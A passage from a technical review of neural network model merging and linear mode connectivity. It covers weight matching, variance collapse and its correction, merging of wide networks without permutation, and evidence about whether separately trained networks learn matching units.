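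$$\sum_{\ell,i,j}s^{A}_{\ell,i}\,s^{B}_{\ell,j}\,\big(u^{A}_{\ell,i}\cdot P_\ell u^{B}_{\ell,j}\big)\big(v^{A}_{\ell,i}\cdot P_{\ell-1}v^{B}_{\ell,j}\big).$$

Each term is large when a direction in A and a direction in B agree on both the input and the output side, and it is weighted by the product of their singular values. Two directions with singular value 10 therefore count a hundred times as much as two equally well-aligned directions with singular value 1. As a result, the search mostly matches the directions with the largest singular values.

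The measurements fit this explanation. Ten networks trained from different seeds had nearly the same singular values in their hidden layers, but the singular vectors of different networks were almost perpendicular. Weight matching brought the vectors closer in direction, especially the dominant ones, which have the largest singular values. The activations entering a hidden layer also lay mostly along its dominant input directions, so these directions largely determined the layer's output. Activation matching gave similar results.

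Reordering units can align the dominant directions of two layers while hardly changing the distance between their weights. As an invented example, suppose corresponding layers of networks A and B each have one singular value of 7 and 300 singular values of 1, with unrelated singular vectors. The squared distance between the layers is about 2 × (49 + 300) = 698. If a reordering aligns the dominant direction perfectly and nothing else, the squared distance falls to 600, so the distance falls by about 7%. The two layers now give identical outputs for any input along the dominant direction.

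Alignment in real networks is much less complete. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, VGG11 and ResNet20 reached at most about 0.2, even when only the dominant directions (those with singular values above 30% of the largest) are counted. For the small networks, the merged network scored above 0.8 with each original on those directions.

Two other papers broadly support this account. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) analyses layers whose inputs fill only a small part of the available space. In these layers, units with different weights can compute the same function on every input that occurs. For example, a unit with no connection to a pixel may be able to recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks branched from a single training run, and finds that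 branches share their top singular vectors when they are linearly connected but not otherwise. The account also helps explain why width matters. In wider networks, dominant directions make up a smaller share of the total, so a smaller proportion needs to be aligned.

### Connection without alignment

A low barrier does not require the networks' dominant singular vectors to be aligned. The straight-through permutations in the same paper gave average barriers of 0.06 for VGG11 and 0.12 for ResNet20, but the agreement between dominant singular vectors was only 0.04 and 0.01, respectively. There was some alignment on MNIST, where the agreement was 0.21.

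A test with three networks shows a further difference between the two methods. Networks B and C were each matched to A, then merged without being matched to each other. After weight matching, the barrier between B and C was 0.14 for VGG11 and 0.29 for ResNet20. After straight-through matching, it was 2.17 and 1.69, and accuracy fell by more than 30 points for both architectures. This suggests that weight matching finds structure common to all three networks, whereas straight-through matching, which searches using the loss, finds a permutation that works only for one pair. The barrier between A and B doesn't reveal this difference because it is low with both methods.

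### Why merged activations shrink

Averaging shrinks activations even when the units are well aligned. Let two paired units have activations $X_A$ and $X_B$, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{X_A+X_B}{2}\Big)=\frac{1+1+2r}{4}=\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

Averaging preserves the variance when $r=1$, but when $r=0.4$ the variance falls by 30%, to 0.7, because the parts on which the units disagree partly cancel. Jordan and colleagues call the build-up of such losses variance collapse. In a merged 35-layer network trained on MNIST, the variance had almost vanished by the last layer, and in VGG and ResNet50 it fell more than tenfold. The last layers then produce almost the same output for every input, so the network can't distinguish the classes.

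The formula is exact only for the first layer, and averaging alone can't explain a tenfold drop in variance. If every merged activation were the average of the two originals, and the originals were positively correlated with equal variances, its variance would stay above half of theirs. A larger drop means either that the cross terms (one network's weights applied to the other's activations) are smaller than the own terms (each network's weights applied to its own activations), or that ReLU has made the merged activation smaller than the average. If the cross terms vanished, each layer would return half the average. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) connects this case with very wide networks merged without permutation.

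REPAIR, the method of Jordan and colleagues, corrects each unit's statistics:

1. Run training images through both originals, and record the mean and standard deviation of each unit's sum before ReLU.
2. Set the target for the merged unit to the average of the two means and the average of the two standard deviations.
3. Insert a temporary BatchNorm layer that rescales and shifts the merged unit's sum to meet the target, and pass about 5,000 images through the network to measure the correction it needs.
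4. Fold the correction into the weights and remove the temporary layer.

For aligned ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, this raised the merged network's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original networks. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from below 1% to the 56.5% reported above. The calculation may also explain why networks with LayerNorm merge more easily. BatchNorm uses fixed statistics after training, whereas LayerNorm recomputes its scaling for each input, which may stop the losses from building up.

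The corrected network no longer lies on the straight line between the two originals, and Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their result therefore falls outside the strict conjecture. The recovery in accuracy also doesn't show that the units match, because REPAIR can raise accuracy without any alignment. *Harmony in Diversity* applied it to merged, unaligned VGG11 networks at eight times the standard width, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from random guessing to over 70%.

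*Scale-Equivariant Alignment* instead attributes variance collapse to differences in scale between paired ReLU units, and reports that aligning scales along with permutations removes 74% of the remaining barrier for ResNets on CIFAR-10. Matching scales may well improve a merge, but scale differences can't be the whole explanation. Rescaling a unit by a positive factor leaves its correlations unchanged, and averaging two units of equal scale that correlate at 0.4 still reduces the variance by 30%.

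### Shared directions without shared units

The invented layer with 301 singular values can also reproduce the typical correlation. Suppose both networks feed the layer the same inputs, whose variance along the shared dominant direction is four times that along any other. The shared direction contributes 49 × 4 = 196 to the total variance of the units' sums, and the other 300 directions contribute 300. Paired units therefore correlate at roughly 196/496, or 0.4. Merging leaves the shared part unchanged and halves the variance of the unrelated rest, so 70% of the total variance remains. Two layers that share only one direction in 301 can thus have a correlation, a loss of variance and a reduction in distance close to the reported figures. Merging preserves accuracy in this case if the task depends mainly on the shared direction.

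Matching can line up the units of two networks even if those units had no counterparts beforehand. Suppose both networks respond to the same pattern in the input, but each spreads the response over its units at random, strongly in some and weakly in others. Sorting each network's units by the strength of their response will line the two up. For two lists of 512 normally distributed random numbers, the correlation after sorting is about 0.99. The match is worse in a real layer, which has many dominant directions, because a single reordering has to match the units on all of them. But in a wider layer, each unit has more potential matches that happen to resemble it on those directions.

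However, reordering can't change which inputs a direction responds to. The network's inputs stay in place, so weight matching gains from aligning two directions in the first layer only if both respond to similar patterns in the data. The same constraint applies to later layers because their inputs come from units that have already been matched. Successful weight matching is therefore evidence that two networks share some of their dominant directions. This is a weaker claim than saying that they share units, or that they share individual features. Directions with equal singular values can't be identified as individual features, because they can be rotated among themselves without changing the matrix, so only the space they span is well defined.

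The survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) suggests that separately trained networks may be hard to merge because their singular directions differ, rather than because they learned fundamentally different features. It bases this partly on the networks having similar singular values. But singular values measure only how strongly a layer amplifies its inputs, not which inputs it amplifies, so a layer that amplifies fur and a layer that amplifies sky can have exactly the same singular values.

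## Can two networks connect without sharing features?

It is easy to build two networks that merge well even though no unit in one does the work of any unit in the other. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are both positive for one class and both negative for the other. Networks A and B each have four hidden ReLU units. A uses only the first two, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, and outputs their difference, $x_1$. B uses only the last two, and outputs $x_2$ in the same way. All the other weights are zero. Averaging the networks halves every weight in use, so the merged network outputs

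$$\tfrac14\,(x_1+x_2),$$

which has the right sign for every input. A ignores $x_2$ and B ignores $x_1$, but they merge without any errors because they occupy different units.

If B computes $x_1$ too, still in its last two units, the networks have exactly the same features and merge just as well as before. With this arrangement, successful merging doesn't indicate whether the networks share features. Experiments since 2023 show that some trained networks come close to this arrangement.

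### Wider networks merge better without matching better

Wider networks merge more easily, and a common explanation is that a wider layer has more permutations to choose from, so a good match is more likely to exist. Brown and colleagues distinguished two possibilities. The units of wide networks might resemble each other more closely after matching, or averaging might do less damage in wide networks, however alike the units are. In the limit of infinite width, the units must match because the randomness of the starting weights averages out, but it was unclear whether this happens at widths that people can train.

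Researchers measured the barrier and the matched-unit correlation on the same pairs of networks. Following Jordan and colleagues, they used ResNet20s up to 32 times the standard width and recomputed the BatchNorm statistics after each merge. As the networks got wider, the barrier fell, but the correlation, averaged over all layers, stayed almost flat and far below 1. Closer resemblance between units therefore can't explain the lower barrier.

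Two more experiments point to the second possibility. When Brown and colleagues averaged trained networks without aligning them, the barrier again fell considerably with width. Jordan and colleagues had not seen this because they didn't recompute the BatchNorm statistics for unaligned networks. Brown and colleagues also averaged a trained network with an untrained one whose random weights had the same overall size. The loss of accuracy also shrank with width, even though an untrained network has no learned features to share. They concluded that wide networks are robust to noise, and that each network in a merge acts largely as noise to the other.

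Brown and colleagues also found that, after matching, two untrained networks had a higher correlation than two trained ones at every width except the narrowest. They take this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of units. Because untrained pairs score higher, the correlation between trained units is weak evidence that both networks learned the same thing. Training doesn't necessarily remove common features, though. The units of an untrained network may mostly respond to a few broad patterns in the input, such as overall brightness, so that each has many similar units to match with.

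But robustness to noise can't be the whole explanation. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and colleagues added a random vector to a trained network's weights, scaled to the distance between two separately trained networks. After a modest increase in width, this noise did almost no harm, but averaging two trained networks still did. If noise of total size $d$ is spread evenly over the $m^2$ weights of a layer with $m$ inputs and $m$ units, it changes the layer's output for an activation vector $z$ by about $d\lVert z\rVert/\sqrt m$. Widening the layer from 512 units to 8,192 cuts this change to a quarter. A trained network's weights are instead concentrated in a few strong directions, which adding units doesn't weaken. Two trained networks can therefore be averaged without harm only if their strong directions align or don't overlap.

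### Many good bases, but not any basis

A low correlation between units would mean little if the units themselves didn't matter. The units of a layer form a basis, a set of axes in which to write the layer's activations, and rotating the axes gives another basis. In a network without nonlinear functions any basis works equally well, since the next layer can undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues tested whether the same is true of a small convolutional network that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly:

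1. Apply a random rotation to the first layer's sums, before the nonlinear function.
2. Freeze the rotated layer and retrain all the later layers.
3. Rotate and freeze the next layer, retrain the rest, and continue up the network.

Retraining could not undo the damage. The error grew with each layer and was about as large as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating a single layer also hurt, especially deep in the network. So the units form a privileged basis, one whose axes matter to the computation. Together with the low correlations, this suggests that many bases work well but most rotations of them don't, and that separate runs end up with different ones.

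The early layers seem to influence which basis a run settles on. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to significantly raise the matched-unit correlation, both in ConvNeXt networks on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers on ImageNet. Freezing also made it easier to feed the output of one network's early layers directly into the other's later layers. The researchers suspected that residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, might carry a basis forward. But making this path fully linear in a ResNet20 hardly changed the results.

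### Merging with no permutation at all

Ito and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 8,192 units per hidden layer, VGG-11s at 16 times the standard width and ResNet-20s at 32 times, then averaged them in pairs without first reordering their units to match. The table compares the resulting accuracy barriers at the midpoint, in percentage points, with those for the same kinds of network after weight matching.

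| Network and data | No permutation | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Each figure is an average over three merges, and the merges varied a lot, so weight matching may not have made things worse. But it clearly wasn't necessary, because shuffling the units of both networks at random before averaging them also left accuracy high. The high accuracy therefore can't depend on a particular pairing of units. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, the barrier also disappeared as the networks got wider.

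The merged networks ranked the classes correctly, but their scores were too small. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, whose output depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order, so the merged networks were underconfident and had a high loss. Ito and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying all of a network's scores by a single constant, which they fitted on a fifth of the test images before measuring the loss on the rest. This step, called temperature calibration, can't change which class a network chooses. With it, the loss barriers were 0.066 for VGG-11 and 0.087 for ResNet-20. The networks are therefore linearly mode connected only in a slightly looser sense than the original conjecture requires.

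### Two networks running side by side

The accuracy and the small scores have the same explanation. Suppose the cross terms, in which one network's weights act on the other's activations, are zero in every layer after the first:

$$W_{A,\ell}\,z_{B,\ell-1}=0 \quad\text{and}\quad W_{B,\ell}\,z_{A,\ell-1}=0 .$$

Ito and colleagues call this condition reciprocal orthogonality. We also assume weak additivity, so that ReLU preserves weighted averages of the two networks' sums, and we ignore the biases.

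In the first layer both networks receive the same input, so the merged activations are $\alpha z_{A,1}+(1-\alpha)z_{B,1}$. The second layer then computes

$$\big(\alpha W_{A,2}+(1-\alpha)W_{B,2}\big)\big(\alpha z_{A,1}+(1-\alpha)z_{B,1}\big)=\alpha^2\,W_{A,2}z_{A,1}+(1-\alpha)^2\,W_{B,2}z_{B,1},$$

because the two cross terms drop out. ReLU preserves this sum as well, since multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Each further layer contributes one more factor of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, so a network with $L$ layers outputs

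$$f_{\text{merged}}(x)=\alpha^{L}f_A(x)+(1-\alpha)^{L}f_B(x).$$

The merged network runs both original networks side by side and adds their scores. It predicts the same classes as an ensemble of the two, and the derivation doesn't require the original networks to have similar features.

At the midpoint, the scores are $2^{1-L}$ times the average of the originals' scores, or one eighth for a network with three hidden layers and an output layer. If the average scores for two classes are 4 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 98%. Dividing the scores by eight gives 0.5 and 0, which lowers the probability to 62%. The prediction is still correct, but its loss rises from 0.02 to 0.47. Temperature calibration reverses this shrinkage. Away from the midpoint, one network quickly dominates. A merge with three parts of A to one part of B weights their scores 81 to 1.

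This explanation is incompatible with commutativity, the condition Zhou and colleagues used to explain merging after permutation. Commutativity requires the own terms, $W_Az_A+W_Bz_B$, to equal the cross terms, $W_Az_B+W_Bz_A$. If the cross terms are zero, the own terms must also sum to zero, and the layer passes on no signal. Ito and colleagues found that commutativity fails badly in their unpermuted networks.

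Their other measurements fit the side-by-side account. As width increased, the cross terms shrank relative to the own terms in every layer but the first. At the widest settings, the merged network's scores were almost exactly proportional to the ensemble's. In the fully connected networks, the merged activations shrank exponentially with depth, as the formula predicts, but BatchNorm hid this effect in VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Most units in the second hidden layer were nearly inactive, and the strongly active units of the two networks overlapped less as the networks got wider. This is roughly the arrangement in the four-unit example.

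### Why weight decay matters

The cross terms vanish only if each network's weights respond to few of the directions the other's activations can take. A weight matrix that responds to few directions has low rank. Weight decay can produce such matrices during training. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the training data keep offsetting the shrinkage.

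Width then makes collisions rarer. Suppose each network's weights respond to 50 directions in a layer, and the two sets are unrelated. In a layer of 512 units, A's 50 directions capture on average 50/512, or about 10%, of the squared length of B's activations. In a layer of 8,192 units, they capture 0.6%. (The numbers are invented, and real activations aren't randomly oriented, but the principle is the same.) Low rank alone doesn't guarantee that two networks have different active units. Ito and colleagues note this, and rely on the observation that rank and the number of active units changed together in their experiments.

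The researchers trained most of their networks with a weight decay of 0.003. When they reduced it to 0.0001, wide VGG-11s and ResNet-20s had large barriers again, the cross terms no longer vanished, and weak additivity failed. Training with a different optimizer, Sophia, also left clear barriers in every case except MNIST, although they didn't retune its settings. So width alone isn't enough for networks to merge without permutation; training must also leave them enough room for each other.

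### Permutations that keep networks apart

If two networks can coexist by avoiding each other, a permutation can help them do it. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, searched for the order of B's units that makes the cross terms as small as possible:

$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb E\Big[\lVert W_A P z_B\rVert^2+\lVert W_B P^{\top} z_A\rVert^2\Big].$$

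Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the activations of one hidden layer, $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the weights of the next, and the average is over a sample of images. The search favors a permutation that puts B's strongly active units in positions where A's next layer has small weights, and vice versa. It doesn't favor pairing units that respond alike.

Each layer poses a separate quadratic assignment problem. The researchers solve each one approximately by moving through weighted averages of permutations, as Crisostomi and colleagues did. For CIFAR-10, they needed activations from only 450 images. A second version uses no images and estimates the cross terms from the weights of adjacent layers. The table gives the test accuracy of the merged networks in percent, with widths relative to the standard design.

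| Network and data | Originals | No permutation | Weight matching | Small cross terms, from weights | Small cross terms, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| VGG-11 ×1, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20 ×16, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11 ×2, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
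| ResNet-20 ×32, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 | 73.2 |

VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 is the most telling case because the network has its normal width. All the methods merged the same pairs of networks. Weight matching, which pairs units with similar weights, gave 80.4% accuracy. Pairing units so that the two networks interfered with each other as little as possible gave 87.1%, as good as the original networks. The fact that a permutation merges two networks well is therefore not evidence that it pairs similar units. Weight matching did better only on MNIST.

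These networks used a strong weight decay of 0.003, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat. The ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 reached 91.9% at 16 times the standard width, whereas Jordan and colleagues report 93.6% for ResNet20s with BatchNorm under their own training settings. It is an open question whether the method works as well on networks with ordinary weight decay.

### Networks trained on different data

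Networks can be merged even when their training data have almost nothing in common. In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) studied pairs of datasets in which every input from one is nearly orthogonal to every input from the other. They merged the two networks by adding their weights instead of averaging them.

Their argument is simplest for a single hidden layer. Each training step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to a unit's incoming weights, while weight decay shrinks the existing weights. After $t$ steps with step size $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the incoming weights are a weighted sum of training inputs plus the random starting weights multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$. Inputs from the other dataset are nearly orthogonal to the weighted sum, and the starting weights fade. Their main experiments used a step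 size of 1, weight decay of 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, which leaves about 0.005% of the starting weights. Each network therefore hardly responds to the other's inputs, so on each dataset the summed network behaves like the network trained on that dataset.

In experiments with artificial data, the summed network's training loss came close to that of the separate networks on both tasks. With too little weight decay, a substantial gap remained. Adding two networks trained on the same task also worked badly, because their inputs are not orthogonal and nothing makes the cross terms vanish.

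Natural image datasets aren't orthogonal either, but a suitable permutation can still keep the networks from interfering with each other. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai trained networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10, with five classes each, and added their weights after using a permutation to minimize the cross terms. For ResNet-20 at 16 times the standard width, the summed network classified 83.3% of the combined test images correctly, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the originals. They also merged a network for handwritten digits with one for clothing, and the merged network's scores were almost exactly proportional to the ensemble's. Weight matching did worse than no permutation in all these experiments. The CIFAR-10 task was somewhat easier than ordinary classification because the halves shared five outputs, with the first, for example, standing for both airplanes and dogs.

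When the cross terms are zero, layer $\ell$ of the summed network has activations $z_{A,\ell}+z_{B,\ell}$. Unlike averaging, adding doesn't shrink the activations, so the scores need no calibration.

But a summed network that performs well doesn't show that a barrier-free path connects the two networks, because the sum $\theta_A+\theta_B$ is twice the midpoint of the straight line between them and generally lies off that line. For networks trained on the same data, though, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai found low calibrated loss throughout the triangle between A, the reordered B and their sum. With different data, even a low barrier along the line would be weak evidence that the merged network performs well. The barrier compares the merged network with the two originals on one common set of inputs, and each original does badly on the half it never saw. A mediocre merged network could therefore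 have a barrier of zero or less, so the ensemble is a better standard of comparison.

The original networks may still have had features in common. Two networks trained on different halves of CIFAR-10 probably both detect edges and textures. The merges show only that the method doesn't need to pair such features.

### Does weight matching work by similarity?

A defender of the original inference could reply that these cases are special because they involve extreme widths, strong weight decay or permutations designed to keep networks apart. They could argue that weight matching at ordinary widths may work because the paired units are similar.

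*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* found that weight matching aligns dominant singular vectors, which is good evidence that it connects networks by aligning shared features. In their own wide networks, Ito and colleagues found that weight matching increased the overlap between strongly active units rather than keeping them separate. It also brought the networks closer to commutativity. Jordan and colleagues' aligned ResNet18s, which merged well after correction, had the standard width, far below the widths at which unpermuted networks merged well in Ito and colleagues' experiments.

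Even with this reply, a low barrier doesn't show that two networks share features. The evidence that weight matching relies on similarity comes from measuring singular vectors and activations. The barrier alone couldn't have provided it, because straight-through permutations gave equally low barriers with almost no alignment. The similarity is also limited to some dominant directions rather than whole units. The correlation between matched units stays flat as networks get wider, so it can't explain the drop in the barrier with width. Many merges may well combine both mechanisms, with the networks sharing a few strong directions and barely interfering on the rest.

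### Telling the two cases apart

The two mechanisms make different predictions about the inside of a merged network. The table states them for the midpoint.

| Measurement | Paired units do similar work | Networks run side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Cross terms compared with own terms | Similar size and direction | Close to zero |
| Size of merged activations in layer $\ell$, relative to the originals' average | Close to 1 | About $2^{1-\ell}$ |
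| Positions of strongly active units | Mostly the same | Mostly different |
| Accuracy after randomly reshuffling one network before averaging | Falls | Stays high if the networks are wide enough |

The size of the cross terms is the most direct test. Ito and colleagues measure it as the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert W_{A,\ell}\,z_{B,\ell-1}\rVert}{\mathbb E\,\lVert W_{A,\ell}\,z_{A,\ell-1}\rVert}.$$

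A ratio near zero means that A's weights hardly respond to B's activations. A ratio near 1 is ambiguous. If the two vectors also point the same way, B's activations can stand in for A's, which is good evidence of similarity. If they point in unrelated directions, the networks are interfering with each other, and the merge will probably fail.

Activation size is informative only before correction, because REPAIR and recomputed BatchNorm statistics both restore the scale. Averaging imperfectly matched units also reduces variance, but if the units are positively correlated and have equal variance, their average keeps more than 70% of their standard deviation. In the side-by-side case, only an eighth of the average remains by the fourth layer.

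Reshuffling is the easiest test to run, but it is conclusive only if accuracy holds, which shows that the pairing of units didn't matter. If accuracy falls, the permutation may have been pairing similar units, or it may have been keeping the cross terms between the networks small. The standard-width VGG-11s reached 87.1% accuracy when merged with small cross terms and 60.9% when merged in arbitrary order, so reshuffling would sharply reduce accuracy there too.

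In one check, Ito and colleagues applied network A's next layer to the merged activations and found that the result pointed in nearly the same direction as in A alone. This would also happen if A and B had identical activations, so the check doesn't show whether the two networks share features.

Even a clear result in favour of the side-by-side account does not show whether the two networks share features. In the four-unit example, the cross terms are zero whether B computes $x_2$ or the same $x_1$ as A.

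## How alike are matched units?

Two networks can merge well even if their matched units are not similar, so researchers have to measure that similarity directly. Jordan and colleagues reported a typical correlation of about 0.4 between matched units. This is an average, so it could come from many moderately correlated pairs or from a few near-perfect pairs among many unrelated ones. *Convergent Learning* compared four image classifiers in 2015 and found that some units had almost exact counterparts and others had none.

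### Which units have a counterpart

All four networks were variants of AlexNet, an early design with five convolutional layers. The researchers trained them on ImageNet from different random starts, and their accuracies fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. They recorded each unit's activations on the validation images, then paired units in the same layer of different networks, both one-to-one and under the looser rule that lets several units share a partner.

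In the first layer, the two rules mostly gave the same partner for units with close matches. Where they differed, the one-to-one rule often gave a much worse match. Under the looser rule, the correlations still ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so the one-to-one constraint can't explain the low correlations. The table gives the share of units in one network that had a match in another with a correlation above 0.5.

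| Convolutional layer | Units with a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 25% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a modest threshold, since one unit then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. Correlation also misses relationships that aren't linear, so the researchers repeated the matching with mutual information, which detects any statistical dependence. The results were much the same, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer didn't change.

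Units that detect the same thing can differ in how strongly they activate, which correlation does not measure. One network had a second-layer unit for horizontal lines with an average activation of 121.8. Similar units in two of the other networks averaged about 27.

### Several units in place of one

A unit with no single counterpart may still correspond to a few units taken together. To test this, the researchers predicted each unit of network B from a weighted sum of network A's units in the same layer, with a penalty on the size of the weights:

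$$\min_W\ \mathbb E\,\lVert Z_B-WZ_A\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}| .$$

The penalty drives most weights to zero, leaving only the units of A that help most in predicting each unit of B. On average, 4.7 of 96 units remained in the first layer and 2.5 of 256 in the second. The prediction error was 0.235 in the first layer and 0.392 in the second, compared with 0.170 and 0.372 for a map that could use every unit freely. The strongest penalty, which presumably removed nearly all the weights, gave errors of about 0.5 in every layer.

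Grouping units by their correlations gave a similar result. In one case, four units in one network and three in another all responded to green objects. *Convergent Learning* concludes that separate networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but often span them with different units.

The evidence for this comes mainly from the first two layers. In the other three, even the best maps had errors of 0.38 to 0.44. The researchers couldn't tell whether the networks really differed there or whether the maps were badly trained.

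### Permutations, rotations and linear maps

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, measured how much freedom a map needs to turn one network's activations into another's. They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with different random seeds within each pair. For every convolutional layer, they looked for the matrix $M$ that minimizes $\lVert Z_B-MZ_A\rVert^2$ under three rules:

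1. $M$ may only reorder the units.
2. $M$ may rotate or reflect the whole set of activations, which is called a Procrustes map.
3. $M$ may be any matrix.

Each map $M$ was fitted on four fifths of the images. Its score is the correlation between $Z_B$ and $MZ_A$ on the remaining fifth, so fitting noise did not raise the score. To keep the calculation manageable, the analysis used only the activation at the center of each channel's image grid, which may understate the similarity of channels whose responses are slightly shifted.

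Rotations scored almost as high as unrestricted linear maps, while permutations scored lower. All three scores were highest in the first layers and declined with depth. Kapoor and colleagues report that alignment stayed above 0.5 in deep layers. They must mean alignment by rotations and unrestricted linear maps, because some permutation scores were close to 0.2. Scores above 0.5 in deep layers suggest that the poor linear maps in the upper layers of the 2015 networks may have been partly caused by the method.

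To test whether the units themselves matter, they then multiplied one network's activations by a random rotation $Q$ and searched again for the best permutation. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between activation vectors, and a Procrustes or linear map can undo it. A permutation can't undo it, so the permutation score should fall if the two networks' original axes were aligned. The table shows the lowest and highest permutation scores among the layers of each ImageNet network.

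| Network | Original axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |

Rotation lowered the score in almost every layer. The exception was one layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100, which scored about 3% higher after rotation. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, Kapoor and colleagues report drops of 10% to 202%. A positive score can't fall by 202% and stay positive, so these percentages are presumably relative to the rotated score. The largest drop would then mean that the original score was about three times the rotated one. Rotation also lowered the average permutation score of a ResNet50 trained without labels by about 15%.

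The researchers conclude that convolutional networks converge on shared axes as well as a shared overall geometry. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) had already found, by gradually changing the basis, that axes align across different networks more than expected by chance. Their measure extends permutation matching to layers of different widths by letting a unit split its match among several partners.

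The rotated scores also show that a moderate correlation proves little. After a random rotation, each axis is an arbitrary mixture of units, so there is no reason to expect a counterpart in the other network. Matching still reached 0.581 in one layer of ResNet18, well above the typical 0.4, presumably because the two networks share some strong directions.

### Vision transformers

Kapoor and colleagues found no comparable shared axes in vision transformers. Rotation barely changed the permutation score in any layer, and they concluded that features in these networks lie along axes that vary from run to run.

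However, they measured the vector that each layer produces for a special token that summarizes the image, not the units that apply a nonlinear function. This vector is normally part of the residual stream, the running sum that passes from block to block. As Brown and colleagues note, the residual stream has no obvious operation that acts on its entries one at a time, so there is less reason to expect its axes to matter. The result therefore doesn't show that transformers' hidden units lack counterparts, and direct comparisons of those units have found some.

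### When alignment appears, and where it breaks down

Nearly all of the alignment, as measured with Procrustes maps, was present after the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. Networks at that stage were already well aligned with fully trained ones. In small Pythia language models, alignment peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (pieces of text), although the models kept improving up to 300 billion.

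Kapoor and colleagues infer that the shared architecture and the statistics of the inputs cause most of the convergence. This counts against the idea that networks become alike because a hard task has few good solutions. But Procrustes scores don't depend on the choice of axes, so they can't show when individual units come to match. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures may miss later changes that matter for the task.

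The alignment of deep layers depends on the images used to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on 17 altered sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The first layers remained about as well aligned as on ordinary images, but the deeper layers were less well aligned. Alignment in the deeper layers was higher on the image sets that the networks classified more accurately. A matched-unit correlation measured on ordinary test images may therefore overstate how alike two units are in general.

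### What each baseline tests

Brown et al. and Kapoor et al. both found permutation scores well above 0 and well below 1, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions. Kapoor et al. compared trained networks with rotated copies and found evidence of convergence. Brown et al. compared trained networks with untrained ones, which mostly matched better, and found evidence against convergence.

The two findings are compatible. Here is an invented set of permutation scores that would produce both.

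| | Original axes | One network rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained networks | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Two untrained networks | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Kapoor and colleagues compare the values in the top row. Rotation preserves everything the trained networks have in common except their axes, so the gap of 0.15 estimates how much the particular units contribute to the match. The gap doesn't show that training produced this agreement, since the architecture might align the axes even without training.

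The left-hand column shows the comparison Brown and colleagues make, between untrained and trained networks. The untrained networks have the same architecture and receive the same images, so they show how much matching is possible without learning. In this example, training lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.45. Nearly all of the untrained score remains after rotation, so it reflects broad patterns that any set of axes would pick up. The trained networks share less of this general structure but more at the level of units, so their lower score doesn't mean that their units have less in common.

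The conclusion could change if the number in the bottom right cell were different. If two untrained networks scored 0.30 after rotation, their units would contribute 0.20 to the match, more than the trained networks' units do. Testing whether training makes units more alike requires all four scores for the same architecture.

The fourth score would also help with a flaw in the rotated baseline. Rotation changes the distribution of activations as well as the axes. A ReLU unit outputs zero for many inputs, whereas a mixture of hundreds of units usually has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and this mismatch limits how strongly the two can correlate. If a unit's input sum is normally distributed around zero, the correlation between its output and any normally distributed mixture can't exceed about 0.86. The limit is lower for units that are active less often. Some of the gap between original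 and rotated scores could therefore come from the nonlinear function rather than from shared features, and two untrained networks would show the same effect.

### Units that recur in language models

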